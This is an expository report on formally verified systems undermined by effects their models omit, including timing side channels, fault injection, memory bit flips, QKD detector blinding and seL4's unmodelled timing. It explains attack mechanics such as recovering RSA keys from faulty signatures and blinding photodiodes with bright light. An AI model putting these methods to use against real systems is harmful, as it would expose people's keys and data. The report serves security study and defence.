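# Formally verified systems undermined by effects their models left out

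## What a proof about a system says and what it assumes

Formal verification is the use of written or machine-checked mathematics to prove that a model of a computer system satisfies a specification. Its advantage over testing is that a proof covers every input rather than a sample. Engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries, messaging protocols and parts of processors. In cases from the 1970s to 2026, some verified systems failed even though their proofs were sound, because the models left out a real effect, such as the time a calculation takes or an electrical disturbance between neighbouring memory cells.

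A model is the mathematical description of the system and its surroundings that the proof reasons about. It is usually a state machine, with a set of possible states and a rule that takes each state to the next. A specification is a precise statement of a property the system should have. A readable example comes from lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The main theorem, as given in Lean (2026), is that decompressing the compressed form of any data returns the original, provided the data is no larger than a limit the caller sets. That size condition is an assumption stated in the theorem. Other assumptions are not stated there, such as that the supporting code that allocates memory works, that the processor adds correctly, and that stored bits do not change.

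Write M for the model, S for the real system and φ for the property. The proof establishes that M satisfies φ. What the owner of the system wants to know is whether S has φ, and to get from one to the other takes a further premise:

If S behaves as M describes, in every respect that bears on φ, then S has φ.

A proof shows that a system has a property if certain assumptions hold, but it does not show that they hold. In *BP*, a paper on the fine print of formal proofs, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) distinguish a proof, which is deductive and concerns an abstraction, from a claim that a real system is secure, which is inductive and rests on observation. No observation can therefore refute a sound proof. Their example is Rowhammer, an attack in which heavy use of one row of memory flips bits in adjacent rows. A typical model assumes that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it.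 Rowhammer makes this assumption false of the hardware, but the theorem remains true.

The words "in every respect that bears on φ" also matter, because every model is inaccurate somewhere. Murray and van Oorschot examine a proof by Khakpour and colleagues that programs on ARMv7 processors cannot leak data to one another through registers or memory. ARM's manual leaves certain results "unknown", meaning they can vary from moment to moment, but the proof's model gives them all the same fixed value, which almost certainly no real chip does. Murray and van Oorschot judge that this does not weaken the isolation proof, because the manual also forbids unknown values from carrying information that the program could not get otherwise. But the same model could be used to prove that an instruction returns the same unknown value every time, and that result would be unsafe to rely on.

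### The processor as documented and the processor as built

Programs use a processor through its documented interface, the instruction set architecture (ISA). The ISA specifies what each instruction computes, such as adding two registers (small storage slots inside the processor) or fetching a number from memory, but it deliberately leaves out how long the instruction takes. The *Introduction* to the manual for RISC-V, a widely used open ISA, describes the ISA as the software-visible interface to many different implementations. RISC-V's designers tried to remove any dependence on particular internal features.

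Those internal features make up the microarchitecture, the machinery that carries out the instructions. Two chips can share an ISA and produce the same results from the same programs, yet have very little in common inside. The most familiar part of the microarchitecture is the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data close to the processor. A memory instruction returns the same value whether or not the data is in the cache, but the time it takes differs. It finishes in a few cycles, or ticks of the processor's clock, when the cache holds the data, and may take hundreds when it has to go to main memory (Reineke 2026, *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*).

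For most purposes, the instruction set architecture (ISA) is the right level for proofs about programs. If a theorem at that level concerns a program's results, it holds on every chip that implements the ISA, including chips not yet designed. Secrecy is a harder case because an attacker can learn from things other than results.

### Noninterference

To prove that a system keeps a secret one first has to define keeping a secret. The standard definition goes back to Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, who called it noninterference. SRI, the research institute where they worked, explains the idea this way: one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence the outputs that the other part later sees. In the 1982 paper the system is a state machine with users, commands, and a function *out* that gives what each user sees. A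 group G does not interfere with a user u if, for every sequence of commands w,

out(w, u) = out(w with G's commands deleted, u).

Strike out everything the group did, and the user's screen looks the same.

For a program that handles a secret, it is more convenient to compare two runs. Let σ and σ′ be two starting states with the same program, the same public data and the same internal condition of the hardware, so that they differ at most in the secret. Write σ ≡ σ′ for this. Let Obs stand for whatever the attacker can observe of a run. The program is noninterfering if

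for all σ and σ′: σ ≡ σ′ implies Obs(run from σ) = Obs(run from σ′).

In other words, changing the secret changes nothing that the attacker can observe. The definition covers only what Obs returns. If Obs returns the program's printed output, the theorem does not cover an attacker who watches something else. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that *out* carries all the information the system gives its users. In a parenthesis, they acknowledged that users could presumably learn things in other ways, but did not try to describe those ways.

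### A division that gives away its divisor

Reineke describes a toy processor that makes the gap easy to see. Its ISA has two instructions. *li* loads a fixed number into a register, and *div* divides one register by another and stores the quotient in a third. The hardware has two stages. The first fetches and decodes an instruction in one cycle, and the second executes it. Loading a number takes one cycle. Division takes 32, unless the divisor is 0 or 1, in which case the division unit takes a shortcut and finishes in one. The first stage waits during a slow division.

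Now take a program of two lines, with a secret in register R2 and a public number in R1:

    div R3, R1, R2
    li  R4, 7

Suppose the attacker may read R4 and no other register. (The quotient in R3 has to stay hidden, since someone who knew R1 and the quotient could often work back to the secret.) In the ISA model, then, Obs is the final value of R4. Run the program twice with different secrets and R4 ends up as 7 both times. Noninterference holds, and the proof is a single line with no mistake in it. On the processor, the runs look like this:

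| Secret in R2 | R4 at the end | Cycles to execute the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 42 | 7 | 32 |

An attacker who can measure a difference of 31 cycles learns whether the secret is one of the values 0 and 1, but can't use the timing to distinguish 0 from 1, or 42 from 43. How much this matters depends on the secret. If it is equally likely to be any 32-bit number, the fast case occurs about once in two billion times, and the attacker usually learns almost nothing. If the secret is a yes-or-no flag, the timing reveals it completely when it is stored as 1 or 2, but not at all when it is stored as 0 or 1.

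It is tempting to blame the processor, but by the usual standard the processor is correct. The definition of correctness that Reineke uses, ISA compliance, looks at the registers and memory each time an instruction completes and requires that the sequence match the one the ISA prescribes, with no changes in between. Cycles spent waiting drop out of the comparison. A division unit that took a thousand cycles for odd divisors and three for even ones would pass just as well. The proof about R4 is correct and so is the chip; what fails is the inference that the secret is safe. To repair it one has to widen Obs to include the moments at which instructions complete, whereupon the proof no longer goes through, as it should not. (A leakage contract, which states at the level of the ISA everything a processor's timing may reveal, lets a programmer do this without studying the chip.)

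Real division instructions have the same weakness. RISC-V's *Zkt Extension* (2024) is an optional promise that certain instructions take the same time whatever data they work on. Multiplication is on the list and division is not; cryptographers, the document remarks, typically assume that division time varies. Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025), in *KyberSlash*, showed what follows when such a division slips through. Kyber is a method for agreeing on encryption keys, built to withstand quantum computers, which the US standards institute NIST has adopted. The programmers of its official reference code had avoided the familiar leaks: no secret decided a branch or a memory address. But the code divided a secret-dependent number by the constant 3329. Compilers often turn a division by a constant into a multiplication, and under a common setting that favours small programs they may leave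 it as a division. By timing it on a Raspberry Pi 2, the team recovered the secret key in ten trials out of ten, within two to four hours each. A related division elsewhere in the code yielded the key on a small Arm microcontroller within four minutes. (In Kyber the sensitive number is the one being divided, where in the toy program it is the divisor.)

The reference code relied on a coding discipline rather than a proof, so KyberSlash did not undermine a proof. It does show how much verification depends on what the verifier puts into the model. Some of the team found the first flaw while trying to verify a Rust version of Kyber. Their checker had a rule that division may leak its inputs, and it flagged the line immediately. It missed the second flaw because they had wrongly labelled an intermediate ciphertext as public. Once they corrected the label, it flagged that line too. Even then,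 Bernstein and colleagues point out, the guarantee covers the source code, and a compiler or microarchitecture can still introduce a leak.

### Three ways for a verified system to fail

Goguen and Meseguer divided the work of securing a system into four stages: find out what its users need, express that as a formal requirement, model the system, and prove that the model meets the requirement. They observed that only the proof is purely mathematical. A verified system can still fail because of a mistake in any of the earlier stages or in its implementation.

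Sometimes the implementation differs from the model. Lean-zip supplies a clean case, which kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported in April 2026. An AI agent ran about 105 million automated trials against the code and found no memory errors in the part that carried proofs. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code whose correctness every Lean proof takes for granted. Asked for a block of memory close to the largest size that a 64-bit number can express, the runtime overflowed its own arithmetic and set aside about 23 bytes. (The agent also crashed lean-zip's archive reader, but nobody had proved anything about the archive reader.)

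A specification can also state the wrong property. Lean-zip's main theorem requires that decompression undo compression. Lean-zip does make files smaller, but this theorem alone does not guarantee it, because two functions that merely copied their input would also satisfy the theorem.

In the division example, the chip matches its documentation, and the property, that the attacker should learn nothing about the secret, is the right one to want. The problem is an omitted effect, which is a real influence on or by the system that the model does not represent. This report is about omitted effects. A bug in the runtime is an implementation error, and it is fixed by making the runtime match its description. The same approach cannot fix a chip that leaks through its timing, because the chip already matches its description.

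Some failures combine a flaw in the code with a gap in the model. Murray and van Oorschot describe one in seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. The kernel failed to clear a small piece of processor state when switching between programs, and the proof did not expose the mistake because the hardware model left that state out. An incorrect proof is a separate problem that can be set aside here. For example, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug in Lean that made the checker accept a bogus proof of the theorem.

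### The fine print

Chong, Guttman and colleagues (2016), in *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security*, wrote that formal methods can prove a system "secure against all possible attacks (up to modeling assumptions)". Murray and van Oorschot suspect that most people take "secure" to mean that a system withstands every attack there is. With the words in parentheses, it can only mean that the system withstands every attack open to an adversary with certain stated powers of computing and observing. The two-line program is secure in this sense because no attacker, however clever, can gain anything by reading R4, but the theorem does not cover an attacker who times the program.

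People often think a proof guarantees more than it does. Murray and van Oorschot report that in February 2018 Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own website explained why its proofs guarantee no such thing. They compare a list of assumptions to the fine print in an insurance policy, which doesn't help a holder who hasn't read it. Reading the assumptions is hard even for specialists. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it.

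Murray and van Oorschot sort the assumptions by who could do something about them. Environmental assumptions concern how the owner sets the system up, and the owner can enforce them, for example by switching off a feature. Attack-model expectations concern what the adversary can do. Murray and van Oorschot see a moral hazard in these, since one way to get a proof to work is to assume a weaker adversary. Domain hypotheses concern the world itself, for example that hardware performs to its specification. The assumption that leaves out an effect can fall under either of the last two headings, and a proof can depend on it even if nobody has written it down. The absence of a clock in the division example is an expectation about the attacker, while the idea that memory cells do not disturb one another is a hypothesis about the world.

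Writing the assumptions down helps, but *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) points out that even an explicit assumption can be hard to assess. It may be unclear how far the assumption holds for the deployed system and how much damage would follow if it does not. Chong and colleagues add that engineers build computers in layers, each relying on the one below to behave correctly and securely, and that security often fails at the boundaries, where a lower layer does something the layer above assumed it would not do.

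The proof is still useful because it rules out the verified code as a source of failure and narrows the search to a much shorter list of assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot leave open how much a proof about a large system is worth once one of its assumptions turns out to be false. For the two-line program, the answer is exact. The theorem still guarantees only what it did before, that an attacker who can read R4 but has no clock cannot learn the secret.

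## Timing, faults and detector physics, 1973 to 2012

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) described how a program can leak data through its effect on the speed of the machine it runs on. A customer who runs someone else's program on private data wants to be sure that it does not pass the data to its owner. Forbidding the program to write files or send messages is not enough, because it can switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use. Its owner, running another program at the same time, can read the pattern from how fast the system responds. Lampson called such a route a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information. Noise slows the channel, but with suitable coding the data still gets through unless the effect is zero. Lampson believed that a designer could block each channel once it was listed, but doubted that any rigorous method would find them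 all in a system of even moderate complexity.

Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, recalled a meeting in the 1970s about an experimental security kernel for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer. He had just proved that the kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, whose rules stop a process from reading data above its own security level or writing data below it. The kernel's designer then explained how a high-level process could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota. The lower-level process would notice that no space was left, without reading any high-level data, so the kernel leaked information even though the proof was correct. Millen remarked that even one bit per second is a worrying rate when the secret is a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in under nine minutes. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975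 that designers could close channels that used storage with little penalty, but that closing those that used system speed would slow the machine unreasonably.

### Reading a key from running time

A covert channel needs a malicious program inside the system. Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) showed that a program with no malicious code can also leak its secrets to an outsider who only measures its running time. This is a side channel, a route by which information escapes through a physical by-product of computation.

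RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two of the oldest methods of public-key cryptography, both raise a number m, which an eavesdropper may know, to a secret exponent d and take the remainder after division by a public number N. People trusted these methods because they believed it was difficult to work out d from the public numbers, a well-tested conjecture that nobody had proved. This guarantee had the same limit as the proof about the two-line division program, because it assumed an attacker who sees the numbers but cannot measure how long the computation takes.

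A simple program for the calculation goes through the binary digits of d from the left, keeping a running value that starts at 1. If the digit is 1, the program multiplies the running value by m. Before it moves on to the next digit, it squares the value. For d = 5, which is 101 in binary, the running value goes from 1 to m, m², m⁴ and m⁵.

Kocher showed how to use the total times to find the digits themselves, not just how many of them are 1. The time a multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers involved, and an attacker who knows the program can predict it. If he already has the first few digits of d, he can compute the running value at that point for every message he has timed, and work out how long the next multiplication would take if it happened. Suppose it would be extremely slow for a few messages. If one of those messages finishes quickly, the program skipped the multiplication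 and the digit is 0. If they all finish slowly, the digit is probably 1. The attacker then uses the same recordings to find the next digit.

Real timing variations are small, so the attacker needs statistics. Suppose the exponentiation has 128 steps, and each adds one unit of variance to the total time across many messages. Subtracting the predicted times of ten correctly guessed steps leaves 118 units. If the first nine guesses are right and the tenth is wrong, the tenth prediction is unrelated to the step's actual time, so subtracting it adds a unit of variance and leaves 120. The attacker keeps the guess that leaves the smaller variance. If a wrong digit gets through, later guesses stop reducing the variance, so the attacker can detect the mistake and go back.

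Kocher tested this way of choosing between guesses on RSAREF, a cryptographic toolkit, running on a 120 MHz Pentium. One exponentiation took about 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a millisecond, less than 0.1 per cent of the running time. Using 250 timings each time, the correct guess gave the smaller variance in 2,168 of 2,450 comparisons, or 88 per cent. The attack also needed little computation, about four times what the victim had done, not counting wrong guesses.

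Adding random delays is a weak defence, because the attacker can average them out. In Kocher's example, delays a hundred times as variable as the original timings raise the number of measurements needed from a thousand to about ten million, which slows the attacker but is far below the usual standard of cryptographic security. Kocher preferred blinding, which uses RSA's public exponent e to undo the effect of d. The signer picks a random number r, multiplies the message by rᵉ, and raises the product to the power d. The result is r times the wanted signature, so the signer divides by r. Since the attacker doesn't know which number was exponentiated, he cannot predict how long any of the multiplications should take. Kocher added that blinding does not provably prevent timing attacks, and that the average time still reveals how many digits of d are 1.

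### Constant-time code

The more general answer is constant-time code, in which secrets never decide branches, memory addresses or the operands of variable-time instructions. The total time need not be constant, despite the name, as long as it doesn't depend on the secrets. In the exponentiation, the decision to multiply or not is a branch on a secret digit. A constant-time version always multiplies, and then uses bitwise arithmetic to keep either the product or the old value:

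new value = (product AND mask) OR (old value AND NOT mask),

where the mask is all ones if the digit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0. The processor runs the same instructions in both cases. Kocher had pointed out that always multiplying is not enough, because the later squarings and multiplications still take different times for different values. Each of them has to follow the same rule.

The part of the rule about memory addresses owes much to the encryption standard AES. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) documented its selection for NIST in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*. Fast AES software combines each byte of the key with a byte of the message and uses the result as a position in a table. The cache makes the lookup time depend on that position. On many processors, a cache line, the block of memory that the cache loads as a unit, holds 16 table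 entries. An attacker who knows the message and finds out which line the program read therefore learns four of the eight bits in that byte of the key.

The first demonstrations needed only timing measurements. In *Cache-timing attacks on AES*, Bernstein (2004) timed ordinary AES code on a 900 MHz Athlon and recovered 24 bits of the key within a few minutes. In *AES cache timing attack*, Bernstein (2005) reported identifying 105 of the 128 bits from timings and finding the rest by trying the 2²³ remaining keys. Tromer, Osvik and Shamir observed the cache more directly in *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures*. Their unprivileged program recovered the full key of a Linux encrypted disk after 800 writes, 65 milliseconds of measurement and three seconds of analysis. Operating systems separate such programs by controlling what each may read, and Tromer and colleagues blame the idealized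 machine model behind this separation. Virtual memory protects the data in the cache but does not hide which addresses a program has used.

The designers of AES and the NIST selectors had considered timing. According to Bernstein's *AES timing variability at a glance*, they wrongly claimed that it was easy to make the table lookups run in constant time. Gutmann's *AES cache timing attack* (2005) compared their assumptions to "a basic Newtonian physics-level approximation of the world", good enough for most cases. Loading the whole table into the cache beforehand does not guarantee constant time. Bernstein found that on the Athlon, two loads that would normally run together can collide inside the cache, delaying one by a cycle even though both entries are present. He recommended designing ciphers without tables, using additions, fixed shifts and bitwise operations, which he said take constant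 time "on typical CPUs". AES can also be implemented without tables, but in 2004 that made it painfully slow in software.

Constant-time code relies on that assumption about typical CPUs. A programmer can check the rule by reading the program, but whether an addition takes the same time for all operands depends on the processor.

### One faulty signature

Kocher's attack relies on timing a correct computation. In 1997 Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed, in *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults*, how much an attacker can learn from a faulty one. A fault is a physical error, accidental or induced, that changes a stored value or a computation.

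In RSA, N is the product of two secret primes, p and q. The signature on a message m is S = mᵈ modulo N, and anyone can check it by confirming that Sᵉ modulo N equals m. Someone who factors N can compute d and forge signatures. Most programs calculate the signature modulo p and modulo q separately, then use the Chinese remainder theorem to find the single number below N that has both remainders. This is about four times as fast as working modulo N directly.

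Take N = 55, e = 3 and the message 2. The primes are 5 and 11, and d is 27. Suppose that a fault changes the half modulo 11 from 7 to 8, while the half modulo 5 comes out right:

| | Half modulo 5 | Half modulo 11 | Signature | Signature cubed, modulo 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 7 | 18 | 2 |
| Faulty | 3 | 8 | 8 | 17 |

The attacker cubes the faulty signature, gets 17 where there should be a 2, and takes the greatest common divisor of the difference and N:

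gcd(17 − 2, 55) = gcd(15, 55) = 5.

Dividing 55 by 5 gives the other prime, 11. The method works because the half of the computation done modulo 5 was correct, so the cube of the signature still agrees with the message modulo 5 and their difference is a multiple of 5. The difference is not a multiple of 11, because the two disagree modulo 11. A real N is hundreds of digits long and may be infeasible to factor by known methods, but a computer can find a greatest common divisor almost at once.

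This version, which needs only the message and the faulty signature, is a refinement by the cryptographer Arjen Lenstra. *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001) describes it alongside the original attack, which compares a correct and a faulty signature on the same message. In the example, the original attack gives gcd(18 − 8, 55), which is also 5.

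Boneh and colleagues knew of no physical experiment with the attack when they published, and the likelihood of suitable faults has been disputed since. Gutmann (2014), in *Vulnerability of RSA vs. DLP to single-bit faults*, objected that their model includes corrupted processor registers, which seem unlikely now that many processors have error correction on their internal storage. The objection is fair for the paper's attack on programs that do not split the calculation. That attack relies on single flipped register bits and needs on the order of a thousand faulty signatures for a 1,024-bit N. The objection has less force against the attack on the two halves, where any error works as long as it affects only one half, whether the cause is a bug in the multiplication software or a burst of heat.

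The defence is to check the signature before releasing it. In the example, the signer cubes 8, gets 17 instead of 2, and withholds the result. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, added such a check in 2001. A proof that the program computes mᵈ correctly could not replace this check, because the proof assumes that the processor multiplies correctly. Boneh and colleagues concluded that mathematical analysis of an algorithm is not enough, and that the implementation must not leak information through timing or power use or output a faulty value.

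### A flipped bit in the Java virtual machine

The Java virtual machine runs untrusted programs in the same memory as its own trusted parts and relies on types to keep them apart. Each variable has a type that fixes what kind of object it may point to, and a verifier rejects any program that could break the type rules. Researchers had proved the type system sound, with machine-checked proofs for parts of it. The proofs implied that if the verifier and compiler had no bugs, an untrusted program that passed verification could not read or change private data. In *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, Govindavajhala and Appel (2003) noted that all these proofs assume the computer faithfully executes its instruction set. They then wrote a program that passes the verifier and waits for a memory error to violate that assumption.

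The program fills memory with objects of one type, B, and a huge number of copies of the address of a single object of another type, A. It then reads the copies repeatedly. If one bit of a copy flips, the address changes by a power of two, and because the program's own objects occupy most of the memory, the new address probably falls on one of them. The program then treats a B as an A. By following a pointer from there, it obtains two variables of incompatible types that refer to the same place, which the type system should prevent. It can use these variables to write anywhere in the virtual machine's memory. On IBM's virtual machine, a flip in any of 26 of an address's 32 bits was enough.

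Govindavajhala and Appel first flipped bits in software. They calculated that about 70 per cent of single-bit errors in the program's memory would let it take over the virtual machine. When they flipped random bits anywhere in the physical memory of a 128-megabyte computer, the attack succeeded in 998 of 3,032 trials, or 33 per cent, close to the predicted 32 per cent. About 13 per cent of trials caused a crash. Many of the remaining flips did no harm, so the attack could wait for another. The chance of success before a crash was therefore 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.13), or about 71 per cent.

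To test the attack physically, the two researchers opened a desktop PC and placed a 50-watt spotlight bulb about two centimetres from the memory chips. Between 80 and 100 °C the chips began to make isolated errors, and a successful attack took about a minute of heating. In about 15 trials against IBM's virtual machine, the attack succeeded at roughly the predicted rate of 71 per cent. It also worked on Sun's virtual machine. These conditions were favourable, because a real attacker might have to heat the computer from outside and could crash it or damage other parts. Without physical access, an attacker would have to spread the program across many machines or wait for a cosmic ray or other natural cause to produce an error. The researchers estimated that the wait would be several months on one desktop machine.

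The chance that a memory error will compromise security depends on who writes the program. An earlier study estimated that a memory error in the code of ssh, a remote-login program, had about a 0.1 per cent chance of compromising it. Govindavajhala and Appel raised this chance to 70 per cent by choosing the program and arranging its memory so that almost any error would help them.

They recommended memory with error-correcting codes, which stores 72 bits for every 64 bits of data and can correct any single-bit error and detect any double-bit error. They estimated that it would add about 3 per cent to the price of a PC, and many manufacturers left it out. The codes were designed for accidental errors, however, and an attacker who can cause three errors in a word at once may get past them. They therefore also advised logging errors and, when several occur in quick succession, shutting down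 the machine or at least disabling untrusted programs. Rowhammer later let attackers flip bits using software alone.

### Quantum key distribution and blinded detectors

Quantum key distribution lets two people, called Alice and Bob, agree on a secret key by exchanging light. Its security proofs rest on quantum theory and don't assume that any calculation is hard. In the standard protocol, Alice sends single photons, each carrying a bit in one of two encodings, or bases, chosen at random. Bob also chooses a basis at random for each measurement, and gets a random result if his basis differs from Alice's. They then compare bases in public, keep the bits for which the bases matched, and check a sample for errors. If an eavesdropper, Eve, measures the photons and sends replacements, she will choose the wrong basis half the time, and half of those bits will reach Bob wrong. Alice and Bob can detect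 her from the resulting error rate of about 25 per cent.

Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues pointed out in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (2010) that every security proof for quantum cryptography makes assumptions about the devices, and they showed that two commercial systems violated those assumptions. Most systems detected photons with an avalanche photodiode. When the voltage across the diode is above a certain level, a single photon sets off a large current, which the electronics register as a click. At a lower voltage, the diode behaves like an ordinary light meter. Its current is proportional to the light falling on it, and the electronics still register a click if the current crosses a threshold. Lydersen and colleagues shone a steady bright light into the detectors. The resulting current lowered the voltage across the diodes and kept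 them in the light-meter state, where they could not respond to single photons.

Eve can then control what Bob detects. She measures Alice's photon with a copy of Bob's receiver and sends Bob a bright pulse that encodes her result. If Bob has chosen the same basis as Eve, the whole pulse reaches one detector and produces a click with Eve's bit. If he has chosen the other basis, the pulse splits evenly between his two detectors and neither half is strong enough to produce a click. The cases that would have caused errors now produce no click, and Bob discards them as lost photons. On the Clavis2, made by ID Quantique, a pulse of 932 microwatts always triggered either detector and one of 647 microwatts or less never did, so half of a 932-microwatt pulse is too weak to trigger either. Losing half the bits need not look suspicious, because few photons survive the fibre anyway. Eve then listens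 to the public discussion, performs the same steps as Bob, and gets the same key.

The other system, the QPN 5505 from MagiQ Technologies, met the same condition. Lydersen and colleagues did not build a complete eavesdropping device for either product, which they considered unnecessary because one had already worked on a 290-metre experimental link. They notified both manufacturers before publication. ID Quantique introduced countermeasures, and MagiQ said it had discontinued the model.

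Patching the detectors was difficult. The voltage fell because of a resistor in the power supply, but bypassing the resistor did not protect the Clavis2. Stronger light still blinded the diode by heating it, which raised the voltage it needed to detect single photons. A power meter at Bob's entrance might detect the bright light, but the researchers warned that pulses timed to the moment a detector switches states could be too faint for the meter to register. They also thought that a security proof should take the meter's readings into account. They were unsure how to design a detector that nobody could hack.

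### A protocol with untrusted detectors

*Measurement-device-independent quantum key distribution* (Lo, Curty and Qi, 2011; journal version 2012) describes a protocol whose security proof assumes nothing about the detectors. Alice and Bob each send light to a relay between them, and neither measures anything. The relay measures each pair of signals jointly, in a Bell-state measurement, and announces the result. In the basis that Alice and Bob use for the key, a successful result means that their bits are opposite, so Bob flips his. The announcement does not reveal which of them had the 0, so the key stays secret even if Eve runs the relay with detectors she built herself.

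She can announce false results, but Alice and Bob guard against this by comparing the signals they sent in the other basis, where a dishonest relay causes errors. The proof replaces the real protocol with an equivalent imaginary one in which Alice and Bob each keep a particle entangled with the one they send, and measure it only after the relay has made its announcement. Security depends on how well the two stored particles agree, which Alice and Bob can estimate without knowing what happened inside the relay. The proof is better than a list of patches because it does not depend on anyone having understood the detector, so it covers every detector side channel, including those nobody has discovered. APS Physics (2013) described two early experiments with the protocol.

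The proof still relies on assumptions about Alice's and Bob's laboratories. They must prepare their light almost perfectly, or measure how far it deviates and allow for that in the analysis. They must choose their settings at random, and no information about the settings may leak from their laboratories. They also need an authenticated public channel, or Eve could pose as Bob. Lo and colleagues considered the assumption about the light a minor drawback, because Alice and Bob make their own signals and can test samples in a protected room. Fully device-independent key distribution also removes the need to trust the light sources, but they estimated that it would produce only about one bit of key for every ten billion pulses at practical distances.

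In quantum key distribution, the pulses that leave a source may differ in shape, frequency or timing depending on the chosen setting. *The practical issues of side-channel-secure quantum key distribution* (2025) describes fully characterizing these differences as infeasible. An eavesdropper can also shine light into the transmitter and study the reflection, which is called a Trojan-horse attack. In *Source-independent quantum key distribution without pre-sending entanglement*, Liu and Yin (2026) point to newly identified leaks from the modulators that encode the bits, and propose a protocol meant to withstand every attack on the source, known or unknown.

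In *Deterministic QKD source robust against side-channel attacks*, Tamaki, Curty and colleagues (2026) accept that Eve may read the transmitter's settings, and they try to make those settings useless to her. Their modulator applies the sum r + s, where s encodes Alice's choice and r is a random phase from the lasers. Even if Eve learns the sum exactly, she learns nothing about s as long as r is uniformly random and secret. The design needs laser pulses that overlap perfectly, since any mismatch would open another side channel. It also needs the electrical signals that drive the equipment to leak nothing about Alice's settings. Tamaki and colleagues say that essentially all implementations of quantum key distribution, including the device-independent ones, rely on this assumption.

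## The seL4 kernel and the timing its proofs left out, 2009 to 2026

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine and keeps programs apart. It is a microkernel, which means that it supplies only a few basic mechanisms, such as threads, memory mappings and messages, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. A program can act on an object only if it holds a capability for it, an unforgeable token that combines a reference to the object with a set of rights. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) called seL4 the only general-purpose kernel with so complete a formal verification. The proofs left out timing, and the kernel's developers have since measured the resulting leaks and tried to extend the proofs to cover them.

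### Three theorems

The theorem of functional correctness dates from 2009. It took about 25 person-years, by the account that Murray, Matichuk and colleagues gave in *seL4* (2013). Write A for the abstract specification, which describes what each system call should do, and C for a formal model of the C code. For every starting state s and every sequence of steps a,

execution(C, s, a) ⊆ execution(A, s, a).

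The kernel's code can reach only states that its specification allows, a relation called refinement. In 2011 Sewell and colleagues added a proof of integrity, which means that a running program can change only what its capabilities authorise it to change.

Murray and colleagues then proved a form of noninterference, a theorem about secrets. Whoever sets up the system divides it into partitions and decides which partition may send information to which. If two states of the system agree on the scheduler's data, the contents of partition p, and the contents of every partition that may influence p, then after both run for the same number of steps, the contents of p will again be the same in both. The theorem applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C rather than to a simplified, handwritten description.

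Murray and colleagues proved the theorem for the abstract specification, which is much simpler than the code, and then used refinement to extend it to the code. Refinement does not generally preserve secrecy, however. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a specification that lets a random-number function return any integer. A function that always returns a secret integer satisfies this specification but leaks the secret. The team therefore removed from the specification every open choice whose outcome a program could see, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

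The work exposed leaks that surprised people who had known the kernel for years. seL4 destroys an object when the last capability for it disappears, so a partition that deleted its own capability could detect whether another partition still held one. The fix was to keep a spare copy of each such capability where no program can reach it. Such leaks are storage channels, like the disk quota on the PDP-11 kernel of the 1970s. The theorem rules out every storage channel in the state the model represents.

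The seL4 proof does not rule out timing channels. The model's clock counts only timer interrupts, and everything a partition does between two ticks is a single step. The model treats a running program as a deterministic function of the registers and memory it may read. On a real processor, how far a program gets before the next tick also depends on what other programs have left in the cache. Murray and colleagues listed shared caches among the leaks that "certainly exist" in seL4, along with system calls made just before a time slice ends, which can delay the start of the next partition. They left both open because the remedies slow the system, and how much slowdown is acceptable depends on how people use it. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) say more bluntly in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* that the verification includes no notion of time, so it supports no claim about timing channels.

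Murray and colleagues also imagined someone moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel neither reads nor clears. The proof might still succeed even though programs could pass secrets through those registers. Murray and van Oorschot later described a flaw of this kind in seL4, which left some processor state uncleared.

### The published assumptions

The project publishes its assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

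| Subject | What the proofs assume |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Hardware | The processor works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions and without tampering |
| Hardware management | The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly, so that they do not affect its behaviour |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct starting state |
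| Virtual memory | The developers found all the conditions that make the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally |
| Direct memory access | Devices that write to memory by themselves are absent or do not misbehave |
| Side channels | The hardware model captures all relevant information channels |

In 2013, the proofs assumed that the compiler was correct. On some processors they no longer need to, because an automatic tool now proves that the binary matches the C code. Direct memory access remains a practical restriction because it lets a device such as a network card write to memory without involving the processor, and a faulty driver could make the device overwrite the kernel. Anyone who wants the proofs to hold on a system with such devices must verify their drivers.

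The project says of its assumption about side channels, "We know this not to be the case." The confidentiality proof is still valid, but its conclusion holds only for the channels in the model. The other two theorems, functional correctness and integrity, don't need this assumption. They concern what the kernel does and what a program can change, and a program that times its own memory accesses affects neither. A flipped memory bit is more serious because all three theorems assume that the hardware works.

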